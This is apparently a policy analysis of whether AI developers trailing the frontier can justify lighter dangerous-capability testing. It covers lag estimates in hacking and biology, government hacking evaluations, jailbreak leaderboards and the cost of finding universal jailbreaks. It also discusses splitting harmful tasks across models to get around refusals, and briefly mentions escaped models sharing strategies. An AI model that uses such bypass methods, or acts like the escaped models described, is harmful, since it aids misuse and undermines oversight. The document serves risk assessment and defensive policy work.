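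There are still reasons to trust CAISI's estimates. CAISI published the score on every benchmark, which let Brand identify the three responsible for most of the gap. It also reported that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, which does little to make American companies look good. The comparison of 17 benchmarks also found a lag of 8–10 months on private tests without using CAISI's results, although it and CAISI both relied partly on ARC-AGI-2.

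Other testers have interests as well. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks in that comparison, and has access to most of its problems. If that access helped OpenAI's models, the measured lag of open models would be longer than the actual lag.

#### Models that the leaders have not released

Leading companies often have stronger models than the ones they sell. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, about six weeks before the company launched it through its Glasswing project. A comparison with public models therefore understates how far a trailing developer is behind the leaders. Epoch says its own figure may be too low for this reason, and also because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

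Premise 1 is about what an attacker can already use, so the comparison should exclude unreleased models. Including them would favour the trailing developer by making its model look further behind. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview, but few attackers could get Mythos Preview.

### What a credible claim would contain

No settled standard exists for proving a lag. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible tests as only beginning to emerge. The problems above suggest what a developer should have to provide:

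1. **A separate result for each dangerous domain.** A lag in coding or on a general index should not excuse a developer from biology tests. For each domain, the tests should cover the steps at which a model could help an attacker, since a single benchmark such as the one xAI used for Grok 4.20's hacking ability can miss most of them.
2. **A named comparison model that the public can use.** The developer should give the exact version and release date, and state which safeguards were active in the test.
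3. **Tests chosen in advance, some of them private.** The developer should register the list before it sees any scores, include difficult tasks and publish every result.
4. **Equal and serious elicitation.** Both models should run once with the same tools and budget, and once with the tools that suit each best. Testers should report refusals separately from failures and read enough transcripts to catch cheating.
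5. **A margin of error, and a lag that exceeds it.** On a pass-or-fail test with 41 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of about 15 points either way. With 285 tasks it is about 6 points. NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions it represents, and the second is more uncertain.
6. **An outside check.** Someone with no stake in the result should run the tests or at least repeat a sample of them.

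GLM-5.2's cyber results come reasonably close to meeting this standard. CAISI compared it with named public models on two current hacking benchmarks, published the margins of error and used unfiltered versions of the American models. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. If we treat the challenges as equally hard, that gap equals about 230 Elo points. GLM-5.2 would still be behind if better tools gave it another 147 points and didn't help GPT-5.5 at all. Z.ai could therefore use a government's evidence, rather than its own, to make a fair case that its model trailed GPT-5.5 in hacking.

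The developer could not make the same case for biology, because CAISI published no test of GLM-5.2's abilities there. It would still have to give both models the same expert-built biology tasks.

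## How quickly trailing models reach dangerous capabilities

Even a model that is credibly shown to be weaker than another may be unsafe, because a capability threshold stays fixed while the whole field advances past it. If the leading developers cross a threshold on date T, a developer that trails them by L months will cross it at about T + L.

Let F(t) be the ability of the best available model at time t. A developer that trails the frontier by a constant L months has a model with ability F(t − L). The leaders reach the threshold K at time T, so F(T) = K. The trailing developer reaches it when F(t − L) = K, which means t = T + L, or L months after the leaders.

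The leaders' progress after they reach the threshold at T does not affect when the trailing developer reaches it. Suppose the frontier rises by 50 points a month, the threshold is 1,000 points and the lag is six months. When the leaders reach 1,000, the trailing developer is at 700. Six months later, it reaches 1,000 and the leaders are at 1,300. If the leaders double their pace at T, they will be at 1,600 by then, and the gap will be 600 points instead of 300. The trailing developer will still reach 1,000 on the same day, and its model will be just as dangerous.

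The formula requires an estimate of how long trailing models take to match the frontier in the dangerous capability itself, and it assumes that this lag stays roughly constant. The best evidence on both points is about hacking.

### The UK institute's measurements

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that two leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. AISI had earlier found a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

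The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 narrow tasks, each covering a skill such as reverse engineering, cryptography or finding a software flaw. It rated 18 tasks as suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. V4 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

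The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking. V4 therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, which is outside the published range.

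AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they are easier to attack than defended real networks. However, AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

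The main limitation for T + L is that the institute could not say whether open models would match the frontier's latest advance. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had recorded. GLM-5.2 took four months to match February's models, but open models might take longer to match a bigger jump.

A trailing model that reaches a given ability may also be much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could run V4 about 45 times for the price of one Opus run. This makes it less certain that someone seeking harmful help would choose the better model.

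### Kimi K3's one complete attack

Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on The Last Ones and on the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. The most severe result on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The best American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

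Moonshot could use most of this to argue for light testing. Two governments have shown that its model, Kimi K3, trails in hacking, which is much better evidence than a company's own benchmarks. Kimi K3 would apparently be little help to anyone trying to take over a computer through Chrome. It succeeded in none of 41 tries, so its true success rate on similar flaws is probably below about 7%.

Supporters of full testing would point to the one complete attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from it that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Repeated failures could alert the defenders of a real network, but a criminal could instead attack 22 different companies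 once each.

The average scores may also exaggerate what attackers gain from the stronger models. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Whether Kimi K3 has crossed a dangerous capability threshold depends on where a regulator sets it, and cannot be determined from how far the model lags behind the frontier. Kimi K3 has reached a threshold defined as at least occasionally completing an attack on a weakly defended network, but not one defined as taking over an up-to-date browser's engine.

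A test with only a few runs could easily have missed the complete attack. If the true success rate is 10%, a tester has a 90% chance of seeing no complete attack in one run, and about a 35% chance of seeing none in ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The true rate is uncertain, since one success in ten runs is compatible with anything from under 1% to about 45%.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, above GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) but below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), both from April. They put the lag at 6 to 7 months, and warned that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

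In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured general ability with an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the first public closed model to reach its score, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

| Source | Ability | Trailing model | Closest earlier frontier model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
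| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General index | Ergo | Fable 5 | 177 days |

Some of the difference comes from the date up to which the lag is counted. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December only because 29 more days had passed. Ergo had been out for two days by then, so its lag had barely changed from 175 days. Mantell and Stewart also counted up to the day they wrote, in late October. If they had stopped at GLM-5.3's announcement, its lag behind GPT-5.4 would have been about five months.

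The formula T + L should use the lag at release, because people can start using the model then. The lag on a later date measures how old the best available open model has become. That is useful to a buyer, but using it in the formula would predict a crossing too late.

The choice of task can change the estimated lag even more. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 was roughly as good as Mythos at finding one kind of web flaw, in which a site lets users open other people's records. That would be a lag of only ten weeks. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit flaws in a browser, UK AISI and CAISI measured 24% for GLM-5.2, less than half the 57% that CAISI had earlier measured for Mythos Preview.

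It is also unclear whether the general lag is shrinking. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. These models come from different developers, and the variation between them is larger than any trend. AISI's evidence that the hacking lag has narrowed is a little better, but it comes from comparing only two recent models with models from 2025.

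### Predicting GLM-5.3 from Claude Mythos Preview

According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine them into a complete one. If that ability is the threshold for dangerous capability, then 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model, is a reasonably clear date for when the leading developers publicly crossed it.

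| Lag used | Predicted date for a trailing model |
|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro's general lag at release) | 10 June 2026 |
| 4 to 7 months (AISI, 2026) | 7 August to 7 November 2026 |
| 6 to 10 months (AISI, 2025) | 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027 |

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, just over four months after Mythos Preview was announced. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. The weights were due within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement.

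Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other evidence supports their conclusion. Epoch used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

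GLM-5.3 arrived near the start of the window that AISI's 2026 lag predicts, and nearly two months before the start of the window that the 2025 lag predicts. A regulator who used the lag on a general index would have expected the danger in June, which was too early. At that point, GLM-5.2 was about to become the strongest open model for hacking, and it could not do what Mythos Preview did. For a model like Ergo, whose general lag is much longer, the same method could give a date that is too late.

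This result modestly supports the formula. The window is three months wide, one case cannot establish a rule, and nobody could have made exactly this prediction in April because AISI did not publish the lag until July.

The estimated lag also depends on what counts as crossing a threshold. On Epoch's hacking index, GLM-5.3 was still 5 points below Mythos Preview in October. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai's own testing gave GLM-5.3 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though the two tests may have used different setups. A trailing model can cross a threshold without matching the first model that crossed it, because that first model may have jumped well past it. For example, GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold set at 158 on Epoch's index but not one set at 163. Estimates based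 on the time taken to match the first model will therefore tend to predict the crossing too late.

### What speeds catch-up

GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and has the same base model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, the training done after the base model is built. The new model's scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled, and Z.ai says that hacking ability developed faster than it expected.

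Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, though the company calls this ability "emergent", which may suggest that it appeared by accident. The training worked surprisingly quickly. A rule that required full testing only for new base models would not have covered GLM-5.3 or Grok 4.6.

Distilling a stronger model can save a trailing developer much of the work of discovering good solutions. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, which reported this in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. According to Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been public for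 only about five weeks when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so any distillation must have been quick or come late in training.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 is good in general but weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a developer that trains on Claude's answers will get many examples of programming but very few of exploitation. If this is right, the safeguards on a leading model also slow the spread of hacking abilities to other models.

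The pattern fits distillation, but it would look the same if Moonshot had put little effort into training its model to hack. GLM-5.3 also shows that blocking a stronger model's outputs may not help for long, because a developer can instead have its own model practise on real flaws and use software to check which attacks work.

Trailing developers can catch up faster by using what others have published. They can read how other models were trained, start from another developer's open weights, and train their models on public collections of software flaws. They also know from the leaders' announcements that a capability is achievable, so spending money to pursue it is less risky.

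#### Compute and a wider gap

Compute could speed up or slow down trailing models' progress toward dangerous capabilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. They also found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

As a rough illustration, suppose a developer has a seventh of the compute that the leaders used to cross a threshold. Better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example, and the developer's supply grows 2.5-fold a year. Together these shrink the gap by a factor of 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 a year, so the developer reaches the threshold in ln 7 / ln 7.5 years, or just under 12 months. If export controls stopped its supply from growing, it would need ln 7 / ln 3 years, or about 21 months.

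Both figures are longer than any lag measured for the best Chinese models. A country's share of compute is a poor guide to how much one company has, and a company can concentrate its compute on a single ability, as Z.ai did with hacking. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips despite US export controls. Still, the calculation suggests that a shortage of compute could lengthen the lag considerably if trailing developers lost their other ways of catching up.

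Leaders could also widen the gap by keeping their strongest models private, which would prevent others from distilling them, or by making another jump that is hard to reproduce. But a wider gap in test scores does not by itself mean that trailing models reach dangerous capabilities later. If leaders improve twice as fast after T, the others fall further behind, but defenders get no extra time.

### How much time a lag gives defenders

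People who favour lighter testing can reply that defenders can use the months between T and T + L to find and fix flaws with the best closed models, before attackers have anything similar. AISI calls this period "preparation time". Anthropic designed Mythos Preview's limited release around it, and Fasano and colleagues say that the trusted partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

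The head start helps only the defenders who have access. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by IAPS, a policy institute in Washington, describes the programme as limited to a few major technology companies. After GLM-5.2 came out in June, Saxe objected in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers could now run long hacking tasks out of sight while most defenders still could not use Mythos. He expected an underground market in access to open models. The lag may have helped a small company outside the programme very little, except where the company used software that a partner had already fixed.

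The results so far are hard to interpret. In October, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold, that little had visibly changed a month after its weights were released, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. By the end of the month, after a rush of critical flaws that people called "Black October", Lambert (2026) largely stood by these claims in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but was nervous about them.

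The evidence about GLM-5.3 doesn't show that an April leak would have been fine. By the time Z.ai was due to release its weights, some defenders had been using Mythos Preview for about 20 weeks. The limited damage could mean that people had exaggerated the threat or that the defenders' head start worked.

A five-month head start is also much less useful in biology. A software company can sometimes write and distribute a fix within days, but developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment usually takes far longer. AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities, so the lag in biology might not be five months.

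Using the time well requires knowing when it starts and ends. Full tests of the leading models establish T, but only tests of trailing models can show when the first of them has crossed the threshold, and those results go out of date quickly. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and 37 days later Z.ai announced a model with more than twice GLM-5.2's exploitation ability.

This suggests that any exemption for a trailing developer should expire. The regulator could set the expiry date by adding the shortest plausible lag in that domain to the date a leader crosses a threshold. From then on, it could require thorough tests of every new model unless cheap tests show that the model is clearly below the threshold. For the Mythos threshold, the exemption would have expired on 7 August, a week before Z.ai's announcement, so developers would have needed expert-built hacking tasks ready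 in July.

Using the shortest lag means that some developers will test a few months before they need to. Amazon, which develops Ergo, might reasonably say that its lag is longer than Z.ai's. But testing early would take Amazon only a couple of weeks, whereas setting the date too late could let a model like GLM-5.3 be released before anyone has measured what it can do. Z.ai's two-week delay also suggests that these tests are useful even when better models exist. The company changed its release plans because of its model's hacking ability, even though the model still trailed two American models on ExploitBench.

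## Whether a weaker hosted model adds risk

Premise 2 of the argument for lighter testing is that someone seeking harmful help would use the better model, and premise 3 is that a weaker model therefore adds little risk. Both assume that an attacker gets all the help a model can give. But the developer of a hosted model can limit that help through refusals, filters and account bans. If a stronger model refuses a request that a weaker one answers, the weaker one may be more useful to the attacker.

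### The help an attacker can get

In a hypothetical example, an attack always fails without AI. A leading developer's model would give the attacker a 10% chance of success, but its safeguards block 95% of attempts to get that help, so the overall chance is 10% × 5% = 0.5%. A trailing developer's weaker model would give only a 4% chance, but its safeguards block just 20% of attempts, so the overall chance is 4% × 80% = 3.2%, more than six times as high.

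An attacker can also try the leader's model first and turn to the trailing one if blocked. If the leader blocks 95% of attempts, the trailing developer blocks 20%, and the trailing model's help gives a 4% chance of success, the trailing model adds 0.95 × 0.8 × 4%, or about 3 percentage points, to the attacker's chance of success.

Testing a trailing developer's model is worth more when the leaders' safeguards are better. In the earlier cost calculation, s was the share of the harm that would not happen anyway with someone else's model. If the leader's model is the only alternative, s equals b, because the trailing model matters only when the leader's safeguards work. Full testing was not worth its $2 million cost with s at 5%, but with s at 95% it would prevent $9.5 million of harm on average.

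Other figures give different results.

| Change to the example | Chance of success without the trailing model | Chance with it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.5% | 3.5% | 3.0 points |
| The leader blocks only 10% of attempts | 9.0% | 9.3% | 0.3 points |
| The trailing developer also blocks 95% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.2 points |
| The trailing model's help gives only a 0.5% chance | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.4 points |
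| An open-weight model gives a 4% chance and never refuses | 4.3% | 4.3% | Nothing |

The case for lighter testing holds if the leader's safeguards are weak or if an open-weight model already offers the same help without refusing. The trailing model also adds little risk if its own safeguards are very good or its help is nearly worthless, but the developer would have to test the safeguards or the model to know that.

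Safeguards that block 95% of attempts stop fewer than 95% of attackers if attackers can try again. If attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting past the leader's safeguards at least once and will almost certainly get past the trailing developer's. An attacker with access to only one of the models then has about a 4% chance of success, whichever model it is. Adding the trailing model to the leader's still raises the chance of success by 2.4 percentage points, because it helps the 60% of attackers who never get past the leader's safeguards. Account bans would make repeated attempts harder, and a reusable jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) would make them easier.

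### How hosted models' safeguards compare

In July 2026, researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four companies' flagship models (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). They tried 1,000 random combinations of known tricks and 500 that experts had put together, and counted universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

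| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The two models with no universal jailbreak may still be vulnerable to other attacks, such as methods that adapt to a model's answers, which the researchers did not test.

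Grok 4.5 resembles the trailing model in the invented example. It scored just behind GPT-5.5 in SpaceXAI's August results for CyberGym. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) put the cost of finding one for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24. If CyberGym is a fair guide, someone blocked by OpenAI's safeguards could have got nearly as much help from Grok 4.5. The risk Grok 4.5 added also depends on whether it was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that was already available.

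A trailing developer could reply that Gemini 3.1 Pro came from Google, a leading company, and was also easy to jailbreak. If Gemini gave more help than the trailing model, attackers had little reason to use the trailing model. But Google could improve its safeguards at any time, and at least in biology it did. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous biology questions rose by almost 30% within three months, after Google added blocks outside the model. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.5 Pro refused less often over the same period, while Claude Opus 4.8 changed little.

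#### Gray Swan's comparison

Gray Swan, a security firm, publishes safety test results for newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For chemical and biological weapons, the tracker reports the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards, and it covers 54 models. The attempts include single messages and longer conversations. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

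OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed to block 1.4% of attempts for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. Google's Gemini 4 Neon failed to block 5.7% and 6.2%. Someone who made ten independent attempts at a biological request would succeed at least once about 25% of the time against Astra and 47% against Neon. A single success may not help much, though, because a weapons project would require many correct answers.

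Gray Swan also pays people to attack models without telling them which ones they are attacking. In a late November competition with 24 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, failing in 0.3% of attempts, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. Terra is OpenAI's cheaper line, so a model does not have to be its developer's most capable to have strong safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, similarly attributes improvements in safeguards to companies' effort and investment, not to their models' capability.

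Gray Swan may have a conflict of interest, because its *Research-First AI Security* advertises its work for leading AI labs. But FAR.AI, using its own attacks, also found large differences between companies.

#### Differences between domains and ways of asking

A trailing developer's safeguards can be strong in one domain and weak in another. FAR.AI's experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in the other four domains. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a different biology test, with 46 tasks that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard and 61 that are legitimate. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% on the hazardous tasks and from 7% to 74% on the legitimate ones. According to SpaceXAI, its next model, Grok 4.6,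 was the only system to score above 50% both at refusing the hazardous tasks and at completing the legitimate ones.

That result is more impressive than a high refusal rate alone, which a developer could get by blocking most biology. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* found that Grok 4.6 did no worse on LatchBio's other biology benchmarks. It also found that nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning about a task, while other companies relied mostly on separate filters.

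Developers' own figures are a weak substitute for outside tests. In its April model card for Grok 4.20, xAI reported that the model answered 1% or 2% of harmful requests when a user tried a jailbreak. FAR.AI found ten biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3, which suggests that stronger attacks would have succeeded more often on Grok 4.20, though the two models differ. xAI's figures may still have been accurate for the attacks it used.

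Leading companies' safeguards aren't perfect either. Gliha and Freeman (2026) reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards on four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. If determined attackers can usually do the same, that supports premise 2.

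### When open-weight models already offer the same help

SecureBio's results are also a good argument for lighter testing. Its benchmark, BioTIER, has 398 questions that models should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that they should answer. Fifteen specialists wrote the questions, and SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers. Refusal rates on the dangerous questions ranged from below 10% to almost 100%, but every open-weight model refused fewer than half.

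SecureBio concludes that even the strongest safeguards on hosted models offer little practical security if capable open-weight models answer freely. By the same reasoning, a trailing developer's hosted model adds little risk, even with weak safeguards, if an open-weight model gives better help with the same harmful task and rarely refuses.

This argument does not cover a hosted model that is behind the leaders but ahead of every open-weight model. The open and closed frontiers may be only a few months apart, but a hosted model between them could give an attacker the best help available without strong safeguards. Comparing it with GPT-6.2 Astra alone could not show that it adds little risk, so its developer would need to compare it with both the leaders' models and the best open-weight model in each dangerous domain.

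BioTIER measures whether models refuse, not whether their answers are correct, so it cannot show which open-weight model gives the most help. A developer would need capability tests for that, although it could run cheap ones on both the open-weight model and its own.

### GovAI's three conditions

Attackers might not use the best help available. Williams and colleagues name three conditions that must hold for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level. The researchers assume the two models are equally capable, but their conditions also help in judging a weaker model.

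1. **Attackers know about the riskier model.** Williams and colleagues consider this questionable, because an attacker may choose a famous model over a more helpful one. SpaceXAI offers Grok to the public on X, its social network, so many people will come across Grok without searching for a model with weak safeguards.
2. **They can switch to it easily.** This is also questionable. Moving between hosted models may take only a new account, but running an open-weight model takes hardware or a hosting company, and some skill.
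3. **They gain nothing from using the two models together.** Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because models can have complementary strengths.

The first condition can work for or against the trailing developer. Few attackers will use a model that few people know about, however weak its safeguards, but some will use a popular model even though a stronger open-weight model would help them more. Public rankings such as FAR.AI's may also help attackers find the models with the weakest safeguards.

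Some attackers try a leading model despite its safeguards. In September, ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked efforts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. This partly supports premise 2, but the people blocked might then have tried a weaker model. FAR.AI expects attackers to try several models until they succeed, give up or attract the attention of security staff.

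An open-weight model is an imperfect substitute for a hosted one because switching to it takes effort. Suppose that 30% of the attackers the leader blocks in the invented example cannot run the open-weight model. The trailing hosted model then adds 0.95 × 0.3 × 3.2%, or about 0.9 percentage points, instead of zero as before.

### Experiments on combining models

The best-known test of the third condition is *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), though the models it used are now very old. The researchers tested whether an attacker could do more with two models than with either alone. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is harmless in itself and an easier part that is plainly harmful. The researchers gave the difficult part to a capable model that refused harmful requests and the harmful part to a weaker model that did not, so they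 never had to break the stronger model's safeguards.

In one experiment, the models had to write programs with deliberate security flaws. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of 300 cases, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. In another experiment, which involved hacking scripts, the best combination succeeded 22% of the time and the best single model 11%. The researchers also found that combining models helped with making explicit images and writing manipulative posts for simulated readers.

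They also had each model do both parts itself, to check that the gains came from using two models and not just from splitting the task. This helped much less. With Llama 2 70B, for example, it raised the success rate on flawed programs only from 2% to 3%.

The success rate depended heavily on the weaker model's ability. When the researchers replaced Llama 2 70B with the smaller 13B version, the success rate with Claude 3 Opus fell from 43% to 4%. When they kept the 70B model and replaced Opus with Haiku, the least capable Claude 3 model, the rate fell only to 39%. This is a problem for premise 3, because a new model well behind the frontier could increase the total risk if it works better in combination with a frontier model than the permissive models attackers already have.

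A trailing developer could answer that attackers now have much better open-weight models as partners. A hosted model would add risk only if it did the harmful part better than those models, or if attackers found it easier to use. The experiments are also limited because an AI model wrote the programming tasks and another graded the results, and the gains were smaller when the weaker model was already fairly good at the task. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24% of the programming cases on its own and 50% with Opus.

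*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) made this last point more precise by defining the gain from a guarded strong model as the attacker's success rate with that model's help minus the rate with a weak model that complies. The weak model can succeed alone on easy tasks, so the gain appears only on tasks too hard for it. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that training an open-weight model on a frontier model's answers to harmless questions can bring out dangerous abilities in the open-weight model, so the attacker no longer needs the frontier model.

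Jones and colleagues conclude that testing individual models misses some misuse risk, and that the marginal risk of even a well-behaved model could be large. They want developers to test combinations of models and to repeat the tests as other models come out. That goes beyond full testing of a single model, and the work grows quickly, since ten leading models and 20 trailing ones make 200 pairs. A shared testing body could test the most worrying pairs, which would be more practical than having each trailing developer test its model with everyone else's.

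### Accidents and loss of control

Premise 2 is irrelevant to accidents, because the people harmed are not looking for the most dangerous model. Williams and colleagues' examples are bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and harm to users' mental health. Such harms tend to grow with the number of people using a model, so a weaker model in a popular app could cause more of them than a stronger one that few people use.

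As a hypothetical example, suppose a trailing developer's assistant has a billion conversations a month and gives seriously harmful advice in one of every 10 million, or 100 times a month. If all its users would otherwise have used a leading developer's assistant that made this mistake half as often, the trailing assistant adds 50 cases a month. If half would have used no assistant and the rest would have used the leader's, it adds 75. Either way, the trailing assistant adds harm even though a more capable model is already available.

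This is a good reason to test a popular assistant thoroughly for accidents, but not necessarily for dangerous capabilities. A study of whether novices can make a pathogen reveals little about how a model talks to someone in distress. The developer would need to run other tests and monitor what happens after release.

Loss of control, which dangerous capability testing covers through tests of autonomy, is different because each additional model can add to the total risk. Suppose the leader's model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, and each of ten trailing models has a 0.2% chance. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.99 × 0.998¹⁰, or about 3%, which is three times the risk from the leader's model alone.

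Shared weaknesses could reduce the total risk, since the same circumstances might cause several models to fail at once. Interactions between models could increase it, and Williams and colleagues worry that escaped models could amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies. A trailing model may also be too weak to cause such an event, in which case it adds no risk by itself, but the developer would need autonomy tests to support that claim.

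### What capability tests and safeguard tests show

In the invented example, capability tests would supply the 10% and 4% chances of success, and safeguard tests the 95% and 20% block rates. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should report both kinds of test. The researchers compared four models, all now old, on chemistry questions and on dangerous requests based on those questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, so a capability test would have rated them about equally dangerous. But GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests, and o1 with fewer than 15%.

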